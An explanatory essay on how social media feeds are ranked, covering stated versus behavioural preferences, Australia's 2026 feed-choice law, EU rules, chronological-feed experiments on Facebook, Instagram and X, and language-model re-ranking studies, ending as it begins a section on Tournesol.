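The model doesn't establish that survey answers come from the reflective self. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and they may describe the person they would like to be. Most people put caring near the top when asked about their values, so part of the misalignment in the audit by Epstein and colleagues could come from flattering answers. Living by a value also differs from wanting to read about it. Someone who cares deeply about nature might want to follow an oil company's lobbying, even if the posts about it express dominance and wealth. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking users about the tweets themselves.

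A reply to a disliked post can also be valuable. A nurse who corrects a false claim about vaccines may disagree with the entire post and still be glad to have seen it, but that reply would count as misaligned in the value audit.

There is some evidence that people want more of the content critics object to than the critics suppose. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) distinguishes low-quality posts, which tend to drive people away in the long run, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics. It argues that removing sensitive posts often makes people less likely to return, and that users often prefer such content. Jonathan Stray made the milder point, in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that engagement ranking isn't bad for users in every case. But retention is an imperfect measure of welfare, because people also return out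 of habit.

### The case for trusting statements

People often disapprove of their own behaviour. *Don't Feed It*, a response to the X study, says that the algorithm will make you mad if you let it, and adds "I keep letting it." A ranking system that learned only from this writer's behaviour could not detect this disapproval.

This problem is probably common if Lerman is right that recommenders learn mostly from quick, emotional reactions. She argues that these reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more consistent, especially when people face too much information. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) concludes that platforms should support any claim about long-term value with "explicit, expressed desires" from users or a representative sample of them.

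The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that gave people recommendations based on either their actual preferences or their ideal preferences (what they wished they wanted). *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports that people were more likely to choose the first kind of recommendation and enjoyed it more. But those who received the second kind felt their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This is hard to explain if ideal preferences are only for show. Enjoyment still has value, though, and people who say they would use the service again may not do so.

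### Evidence that could separate them

X already puts a survey in some feeds, and it could also ask people, a day after they reply to a post, whether they were glad to have seen it. If most Democrats said yes, the negative correlation for their replies would be weak evidence of harm, but if most said no, X would have good reason to stop treating those replies as a sign of interest.

To compare whole feeds, researchers could randomly assign people to feeds ranked by behaviour or by stated preference for several months, then let everyone try both and choose. They would need to record visits and ask people how they felt about the time they spent there. If stated preferences are mostly aspirational, people should gradually leave the feed ranked by stated preference and have few regrets. If behaviour is mostly impulsive, they might use that feed less but still choose to keep it.

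People might switch back to the engagement feed because they were tempted or because they had learned what they like. Researchers could address this ambiguity by offering to lock people into a feed for a month. Someone who prefers the engagement feed has no reason to give up access to it, so paying to be locked out of it would be strong evidence of two conflicting selves. Refusing the lock would prove less, because people often underestimate how tempted they will be.

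## Chronological feeds as a legal default

Governments have begun to give users a legal right to choose between feeds. On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which allows the communications minister to require social media platforms to let people choose which feed an app opens on. The government has promised only that the alternative to the recommended feed will contain posts from accounts the person follows, though many news reports describe it as chronological.

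### What Australia has decided

*My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) announced on 8 September a plan to make platforms offer users a choice of default feed. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose between personalised recommendations and posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger children from holding accounts on the main platforms.

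Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, but GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that an app can have such a tab and still return people to recommendations on every visit. A lasting default lets people decide once, at a calm moment, instead of each time they open the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this gives the reflective self more influence, although the impulsive self can presumably still switch back.

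The government has given two main reasons for the plan. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it was about "giving people control". The Office of Impact Analysis's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) cites an official review which argued that a duty of care would counteract companies' commercial incentive to maximise engagement. The law could succeed in giving people control even if everyone chose to keep their recommendations, but it would weaken the incentive only if many people left the recommended feed or companies changed it.

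The legal mechanism is indirect. The September draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends. It also classes recommender features and endless feeds as having "negative behavioural impacts", and the government wants services to protect under-18s from such features.

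In October, before the bill passed, the government dropped a clause that would have let the minister add to the list of banned content, according to The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026). It then made a deal with the Greens, whose Senate votes it needed. The deal raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, if that is higher. It also gave users a right to sue, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

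The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador warned that platforms would censor lawful speech. Both objected mainly to the duty to prevent harm, which is much broader than the choice of feed.

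As of December 2026, Australians still have no new feed controls. The wider duty has a 12-month transition period, and the government is consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work.

The announcement doesn't say which feed people will get if they ignore the notification. The Greens had wanted platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone an algorithmic feed (Macquarie University, *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*). Most experts also preferred that approach, according to Pearlman (2026, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*). Under such an opt-in rule, someone who ignores the notification would see a feed of accounts they follow, whereas under an opt-out rule they would keep getting recommendations.

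### Instagram's objection

Two days after the announcement, Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed. He also said that satisfaction scores drop sharply and that the feed fills with posts from companies, brands and publishers. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) cites no published data for the engagement or satisfaction claims, so outsiders can't tell how long the test ran or what the satisfaction survey asked. Mosseri added that creators who rely on Instagram to reach an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

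Constantin replies that legislators regard heavy use as the harm, so they would want engagement to fall. That is a fair answer to the engagement figure but not to the satisfaction figure. If people are much less satisfied with a chronological feed, that is evidence about their welfare and deserves more than a briefing. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study rated Twitter's ranked tweets only slightly above the newest ones, though Instagram could be different.

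### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, has three sets of rules on ranking. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must list the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. A written description is enough, so platforms don't have to publish numerical weights like X's.

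Articles 34 and 35 apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these services must assess "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, and consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the ranking. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised Australia's draft as narrower because it was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or media freedom.

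Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts meets this requirement, but so does a list of the most popular videos in the country. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* notes that TikTok planned to use such a list for its non-personalised feeds in Europe.

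A ban on profiling may change the objective very little, as the popular list shows. A platform can keep the weights in its ranking score and replace its predictions for each viewer with predictions for an average viewer. The feed is then no longer tailored to a particular person who can't resist arguments about vaccines, but it still promotes the posts that get the most reactions, and now shows them to everyone.

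European users have also had trouble keeping the feed they chose. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they close the app or move to another part of it. Australia wants to close the same gap between offering a chronological feed as a tab and making it the default.

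### Bans, disclosure and choice

Some American states have gone further for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both from 2024, prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. This is roughly a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device. Platforms may still show posts from accounts a child has chosen to follow. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law while NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged it.

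Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s also depends partly on ranking. According to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules*, the features that bring a platform under the ban include account-based recommender systems, endless feeds, visible likes and disappearing posts.

These rules differ in what they leave to the company:

| Rule | Type | What the platform must do | What it can still maximise |
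| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York and California, for minors | Ban | Stop ranking by personal data unless a parent consents | Anything it can measure without that data, such as overall popularity |
| EU, Article 27 | Disclosure | Explain the main ranking criteria | Anything, if it explains it |
| EU, Articles 34 and 35 | Risk assessment | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Anything, if it deals adequately with the risks |
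| EU, Article 38 | Choice | Offer a version without profiling | Anything in the main feed, and anything that needs no profiling in the other |
| Australia | Choice | Let people make followed accounts their default | Anything in the recommended feed, while the order of the other is undecided |

None of these laws forbids a company from maximising engagement. Even the American bans restrict only the data used in ranking. A ban on maximising engagement would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to inspect the company's predictions, weights and launch tests, which together make up its objective.

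In February 2026 the European Commission came closer to judging a design as a whole. It preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act, because TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. In the United States, pressure has come through the courts. Information Age reports that a California jury found in March that YouTube and Meta had designed platforms dangerous for young people, and that Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states. Damages give a company a reason to change its objective but do not specify a new one.

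### Recency is an objective too

A chronological feed uses a simple algorithm that scores each post by its publication time, though people often describe such feeds as having no algorithm. This scoring rule is easy to understand and hard for the platform to manipulate, but it rewards accounts for posting often.

If accounts post at random times through the day, the share of the feed that goes to one account is

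share = its posts per day / posts per day from all followed accounts

Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post every other day and 5 brands that each post 15 times a day. The friends produce 25 posts a day and the brands 75. Of the 20 newest posts, on average 5 are from friends and 15 from brands. Those 20 posts cover less than five hours, so a person who reads only the newest 20 each evening will miss whatever their friends posted at breakfast.

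A brand that doubles its output raises its share from 15% to 26%. If all five brands double their output, each ends up with only 17%, and the friends' share falls from 25% to 14%. Every brand has a reason to post more, but gains little once the others do the same.

This supports Mosseri's complaint about brands. Constantin answers that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. That may be true, but chronological order would give them a new reason to keep posting that often. X's ranking, by contrast, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author.

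A platform could limit each account to two posts a day at the top of the feed, or group an account's posts together. In the example, a limit of two would leave 25 posts from friends and 10 from brands. The feed would then no longer be strictly chronological, and someone would have to choose the limit.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

Facebook had already tested turning ranking off in February 2018, for about 0.05% of its users, according to a leaked account that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described in 2021. These users hid 50% more posts, which suggests that they liked the feed less. They also scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more adverts on the way, so Facebook's advertising revenue rose.

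The largest published test of chronological feeds took place during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users to either their usual ranked feed or one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from late September to late December.

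People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological. Facebook users in the study spent 73% more time on the site than the average American user if they had the ranked feed, and 37% more if they had the chronological feed, so the chronological group spent about 21% less time there. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, or about 11% less time. Mosseri's 50% may be consistent with this, since "engagement" can mean likes and comments, and he gave it as an upper limit. But the published effect on time spent on Instagram is much smaller. Some of the time people saved on Instagram went to TikTok and YouTube, so their total time on social media fell by less than their time on Instagram.

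On Facebook, the chronological feed almost halved the share of posts with uncivil language and showed people more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. It also showed more political content and raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Instagram's chronological feed also showed more of both. A likely reason for the increase in untrustworthy content is that Facebook's ranking demotes such sources, and sorting by time removes those demotions.

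After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in how polarised they were on issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics.

### The emergency changes

Meta changed its ranking during the experiment, introducing emergency "break glass" measures around the election to slow the spread of misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources on Facebook fell by at least 24% after these changes. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude from the experiment that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

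Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results.

Even if the emergency measures had cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% for the entire experiment, a rough calculation suggests that the chronological feed would still have contained about 27% more than the ranked feed would have without them. If the actual amount in the ranked feed is set at 100, the amount in the chronological feed was about 167. Without the measures, the ranked feed's figure would have been 100 / 0.76, or about 132. The true correction is probably smaller, because nearly six weeks of the experiment came before election day, though 24% is a minimum estimate of the cut.

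So the criticism weakens the finding about misinformation without reversing it. Its effect on the finding about attitudes is less clear, because the comparison group had an unusually mild version of the ranked feed for about half the experiment. A more harmful effect of the normal version could have gone unnoticed.

### Why the result on X was different

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did find a change in people's opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. They did this without X's help, by asking people to use an existing app setting.

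Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on several current issues became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Participants who switched the other way did not become less conservative.

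This asymmetry explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2020 experiments. Meta's users already had ranked feeds, so those experiments could test only the effect of switching to a chronological feed. On X, that switch also made little difference to opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and people who used it began following conservative activists. They kept following these activists after switching the algorithm off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds, where those who post often would be especially prominent.

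The experiments' different platforms and years could also matter, and opinions about a recent event may be easier to change than long-standing loyalties. Neither experiment found a clear effect on how much people disliked the opposing party. A direct test would put new users on each kind of feed from their first day, before an algorithm had influenced whom they follow.

### What switching off personalised ranking can change

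A feed of followed accounts has benefits for individuals who want them. It breaks the loop in which replying to an infuriating post brings more posts like it, and it keeps out recommended posts from strangers. Evidence from Facebook suggests that it also reduces incivility and time on the site.

The results from X suggest that the choice of feed is more valuable to new users. Someone who switches after ten years of recommendations still follows accounts that those recommendations helped them choose. Australia's notification could prompt people to review the accounts they follow, or let them start again with an empty list.

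Switching off ranking also won't improve what people post if only a minority of users do it, because of the effect on supply that Clementson describes. If most users switched, publishers would adapt to the new objective, probably by posting more often.

A chronological feed also doesn't help people find good posts from accounts they have never heard of. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, calls the ability to turn off personalised recommendations a sensible start, but argues against treating chronological order as the end point. It would prefer open networks where people can choose who ranks the posts they see.

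The rules Australia is now drafting will face a smaller version of the same problem. If platforms are allowed to demote spam and limit frequent posters in the feed of followed accounts, they can also gradually reintroduce ranking by predicted engagement. Brands will fill the feed if the rules require strict time order, and many people who chose it may go back to the recommendations.

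## Re-ranking by values and instructions that users state

Some researchers have tried to change the criteria used to rank posts instead of switching ranking off. Re-ranking re-sorts the posts a platform has already picked for someone by a second criterion, such as how caring or hostile the posts are. Engineers used to need a large set of labelled examples for each new criterion, but a large language model can work from a written definition. This makes it much easier to test an objective that no platform has adopted.

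### Scoring posts for hostility to democracy

One such objective came from research on American politics, which had identified eight attitudes as threats to democracy whichever party holds them:

- hostility to the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
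- wanting to keep a social distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

Jia, Lam and colleagues turned these into instructions for a language model and called this kind of criterion a "societal objective function". The model's labels agreed with those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. In a lab test with a fixed feed, moving the flagged posts down made readers less hostile to the other party.

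Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, then tried this on people's own feeds. Science published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model gave each political post one point for every attitude it expressed and flagged those with four or more. The extension then showed the reordered feed, which took about three seconds longer than usual to load when first opened.

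The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. All 1,256 people who completed it were American Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. During the baseline, about a tenth of the posts they saw met the threshold. The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. One moved flagged posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them, chosen to match the participant's politics. The table gives differences from the control group, with feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100.

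| | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

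Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between the parties. The comparison gives a sense of the change's size, but the national trend has lasted for decades, and they measured warmth one day after the study. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the group that saw fewer flagged posts. The changes in anger and sadness didn't appear in the final survey.

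Increasing exposure to these posts by 23% had about as large an effect as cutting it by 91%. This may be because the added posts were more intense, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports.

Meta's 2020 experiments found no effect of chronological feeds on polarisation. Daniel Gayo Avello, one of the experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), thought the new study directly challenged that result. Walter Quattrociocchi, also quoted there, thought it helped reconcile the evidence, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. His explanation fits the Facebook results, where the chronological feed reduced incivility but also showed people more politics and more untrustworthy sources, so its effects could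 have offset each other.

The 2024 version found no statistically significant effect on engagement. People who saw fewer flagged posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group. According to ScienceBlog, the Science version found that people who saw fewer flagged posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they did see. The Decoder describes the drop in engagement as slight.

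Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted less of this content. Most people would accept demoting posts that cheer on political violence, but opposing cooperation with the other party is a respectable position in many democracies. Requiring four attitudes per post makes it less likely that a post is demoted for this position alone. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how the change affected their feelings, but a platform would still have to check separately whether the model demotes the two parties' posts even-handedly.

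### Five rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for much longer. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the feeds of American users on Facebook, Reddit and X. The final sample had 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. In the table, SD means standard deviation, and "experience" is an index of how people said their recent time on social media had gone.

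| Ranker | What it did | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change in polarisation |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | Polarisation −0.042 SD, no significant change in experience |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives go against type | No significant change in polarisation, experience −0.064 SD |
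| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | No significant change in polarisation, less time on X |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | Polarisation −0.044 SD, experience −0.068 SD |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed.

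An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers registered ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the 1.5-point effect of these milder changes over months is close to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found after demoting the worst posts for a week.

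Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X is hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms have already found the ranking that keeps people longest, and that any improvement for society must reduce use. The re-ranking might even pass a launch test on X.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on average, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that posts contradicting people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that the replacements may have displaced posts people valued. An operator who adopted either ranker would put a social goal slightly ahead of what users say they enjoy. Moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down avoided most of this conflict, since it reduced polarisation without a significant loss in experience.

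A platform-wide change could have a larger effect. The extension worked only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones, and it couldn't change what anyone posted. If everyone's feed ranked constructive posts higher, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them. They would also have a reason to imitate whatever the classifier labels as compassion, just as publishers on Facebook learned to write posts that drew comments.

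An extension is also limited by what the platform sends it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, notes that researchers have little access to the full pool of posts a platform considers. The social network Bluesky removes that obstacle by letting outsiders build feeds. Researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on Bluesky to one of three custom feeds for two months around the 2024 election, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. A more diverse feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the platform as much, according to Northwestern University (2026).

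### Nineteen sliders

In these experiments, researchers decided which posts were good for people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users decide, using the 19 Schwartz values from the audit of X. Their classifier, GPT-4o, reads a post's text, images and links and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by

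score(post) = Σ weight(value) × strength of that value in the post

Suppose someone sets weights of 1 for caring, 0.25 for tradition and −0.5 for achievement. A post about a village fundraiser, with strengths of 5 for caring, 2 for tradition and 0 for achievement, scores 5.5. A colleague's announcement of a promotion, with 2 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores −1 and ranks lower. The formula is a weighted sum like a platform's, but the weights multiply qualities of the post instead of predictions about the viewer.

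On 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled, the classifier's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others' by 1.07. The classifier did slightly better than one typical annotator, but an error of nearly a point is large on a scale of six. People also disagree about what a post expresses, and matching the average doesn't help a user who sees it differently.

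Two experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed re-ranked by values. In the first, 141 people saw pairs of feeds made from their own For You posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the re-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 89.7% for the value of caring, but only 47.1%, no better than guessing, for not upsetting others.

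In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved several did so 61.5% of the time. Recognition didn't fall much further as people moved more sliders. Some participants felt overwhelmed by having 19 sliders to choose from, while others complained when they could use only two or five.

The 47 people who could use every slider produced 188 re-ranked feeds. Their order had an average Kendall's tau correlation of 0.06 with X's order, which means the two rankings agree on which of two randomly chosen posts should come first about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. The low correlation alone can't support that, because any criterion unrelated to engagement, even alphabetical order, would give a correlation near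 zero. The content of the feeds is better evidence. X's order gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, while the users' settings especially increased the prominence of posts about caring, tolerance and other concern for people and nature.

The settings correlated only moderately with people's answers to the values questionnaire, at 0.39 on average. This supports the worry about using such questionnaires to judge a feed. Recognising a feed also doesn't show that a person prefers it. The participants used the system only once, so the study doesn't show whether they would have kept the new order for a week.

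*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kolluri and colleagues went further and offered 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. More choice lets people describe what they want more exactly, but also makes it easier to build a flattering feed that never challenges them. Milli and colleagues had already found that ranking by stated preference showed people less from their political opponents. To stop anyone from muting a competing value completely, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest keeping each person's influence over a value within a range set by the rest of the population, though somebody would have to choose that range.

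### Instructions that work against each other

A language model can also rank a whole list from an instruction, without scoring each value separately. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this on YouTube's suggestions, which they reconstructed from the viewing histories of American adults. They gave three language models two instructions. The first was only to favor videos that suited the person's recent viewing. The second was also to include a wider range of topics and political views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos.

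The table gives the results for right-leaning histories. Each figure is the chance that a video of the named type ranks above a video of any other type, so 50% means the ranking neither favors nor disfavors that type.

| Type of video | YouTube's order | Personalise only | Personalise with limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest to what the person watched next | 50% | 58–63% | 51–55% |
| On the main topics of recent viewing | 51% | 57–61% | 54–55% |
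| Conspiratorial or extreme | 48% | 50–62% | 24–43% |

With the plain instruction, the models also favoured videos that shared the viewer's politics, although they weren't asked to. Two of the three promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos. Adding the limits reversed this but removed most of the improvement in relevance. The new order was still at least as relevant as YouTube's, so a platform could present the result as a loss of relevance compared with the plain instruction, or as an improvement with no loss of relevance compared with YouTube's order.

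The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't promote extreme videos under the plain instruction. In a separate test, it refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan content. So the company that trains the model can also affect the ranking, through limits that neither the user nor the platform set.

Classifier error is a bigger problem here than with the Schwartz values. The model that labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme found 88% of those that human reviewers had identified, but 38% of the videos it flagged were acceptable. A ranking that demoted every flagged video would demote those too. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and a third person settled their differences. Ghasemian and colleagues re-ranked old recommendations, so no viewer reacted to the new lists.

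### A newspaper's own norms

A publisher may want its recommendations to reflect its editors' priorities as well as its readers' clicks. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, let it set a target share for each category of article. They assume that each reader's preferences within a category stay the same, and change only how much weight the category gets:

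new probability ∝ old probability × target share / current share

The shares are averages across all readers, while the probabilities belong to one reader. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Category | Current share | Target share | Multiplier | One reader before | Same reader after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 50% | 30% | 0.6 | 80% | 63% |
| News | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 15% | 24% |
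| Opinion | 10% | 20% | 2 | 5% | 13% |

The last column shows the results rescaled to add up to 100%. A crime enthusiast still gets mostly crime, but with more news and opinion than before. The publisher can also mix the old and new probabilities to make the change smaller.

Kruse and colleagues tested the method on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Predictions of what readers would choose improved slightly when the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available, but got worse when the target was equal shares of every category. The readers' top-ten lists moved only a little towards the editors' mix. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, the average gap fell from 3.80 to 3.42, while an older method that builds each list to fit the target reduced it to 0.50. Kruse and colleagues haven't tested their method on live readers. The method also controls only an article's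 category, so it can't distinguish a careful crime report from a lurid one.

### Asking in plain language

Categories and sliders limit people to options that someone else has defined. Bonsai, a system for Bluesky, lets them describe a feed in their own words. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, divide its work into four stages:

1. **Planning:** a language model turns the request into possible sources and rules about what to include or exclude.
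2. **Sourcing:** the system collects posts from accounts, lists, hashtags, searches and existing feeds.
3. **Curating:** a language model scores each post against the request.
4. **Ranking:** the system sorts the posts by a mix of relevance, recency and popularity that the user chooses.

The user can inspect and edit the result of each stage. Bonsai builds the feed from the user's instructions instead of predictions based on their past behaviour. If someone asks for climate policy and then lingers on an argument about a celebrity, Bonsai doesn't show them more celebrity posts as a result. But the feed also doesn't adjust when an interest fades, so the user has to update the instructions.

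Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new content, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and felt more in control. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some struggled with and others enjoyed. The study doesn't show how many ordinary users would make that effort. El Malki and colleagues note that many earlier tools for customising feeds have remained niche, partly because people had to translate their goals into detailed rules. Using plain language removes much of that work, but users still have to decide what they want.

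The participants' feedback suggested combining instructions with engagement ranking. Such feeds need a way to resolve conflicts between the two. Meta's new controls raise this problem for far more people. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users the topics it has inferred they like and lets them ask for more or less of each, while the controls Facebook added in October 2026 accept requests in plain language.

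A platform could treat a user's request as a firm rule or as one more term in the ranking score. Suppose someone asks for less celebrity gossip, and the system subtracts 0.15 from the score of every gossip video. A gossip video that would have scored 0.30 now scores 0.15 and ranks below a woodworking video at 0.20. But the person still watches the gossip that gets through, so after a month the system scores such a video at 0.40 before the penalty. Its final score is then 0.25, and it ranks above the woodworking video again. The penalty still applies, but the person would reasonably think the control had stopped working. With a firm rule, their viewing would make no difference until they withdrew the request.

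Neither choice is right for everyone, since people change their minds. A platform could ask before overriding a request, for example by telling the user that they have been watching gossip and offering to lift the limit. Outsiders could test what Instagram and Facebook do by setting up pairs of accounts that make the same request, with only one account continuing to watch the unwanted topic. If that account's feed filled up with the topic again while the other's didn't, the platform would be letting behaviour override the request.

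### The cost of judging posts

El Malki and colleagues list cost, delay and safety among the reasons platforms have been slow to put language models into their main feeds. Facebook has about a second to rank roughly 500 posts for each visit. If two billion people each opened the app once, a language model that judged every post separately for every visitor would make a trillion judgements.

Shared values take much less computation to use, because a post is just as caring or hostile whoever reads it. A platform could score each post once, store the result and quickly apply each person's weights. X already has a language model label posts in this way. An individual request, such as "thoughtful posts about climate policy, but nothing that will keep me up at night", may need a new judgement of every candidate post. A platform can reduce the computation by translating the request into scores it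 already has, but it will then lose whatever those scores don't measure.

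## Tournesol's rankings from public comparisons of videos

Sliders and written requests let people decide what their own feeds should favour, but a platform must still decide, for example, which videos about a new vaccine to recommend to people who have set no preferences. Tournesol, a project run by a Swiss association, asks volunteers to answer such questions together by comparing YouTube videos.

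Much of the reasoning behind Tournesol comes from the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, who later co-founded the project. In *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, Hoang (2020) argued that aligning recommender systems was already urgent because they influence so many people, and that hate speech moderation was also an urgent case because people disagree about what to remove.

### Five jobs and two kinds of wanting

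Hoang divides the alignment problem into five jobs and gives each one to an imaginary character:

- Erin collects data.
- Dave uses the data to infer what the world is probably like, allowing for errors, bias and deliberate manipulation.
- Charlie scores how desirable each possible state of the world is.
- Bob turns Charlie's scores into rewards.
- Alice takes the actions that earn the most reward.

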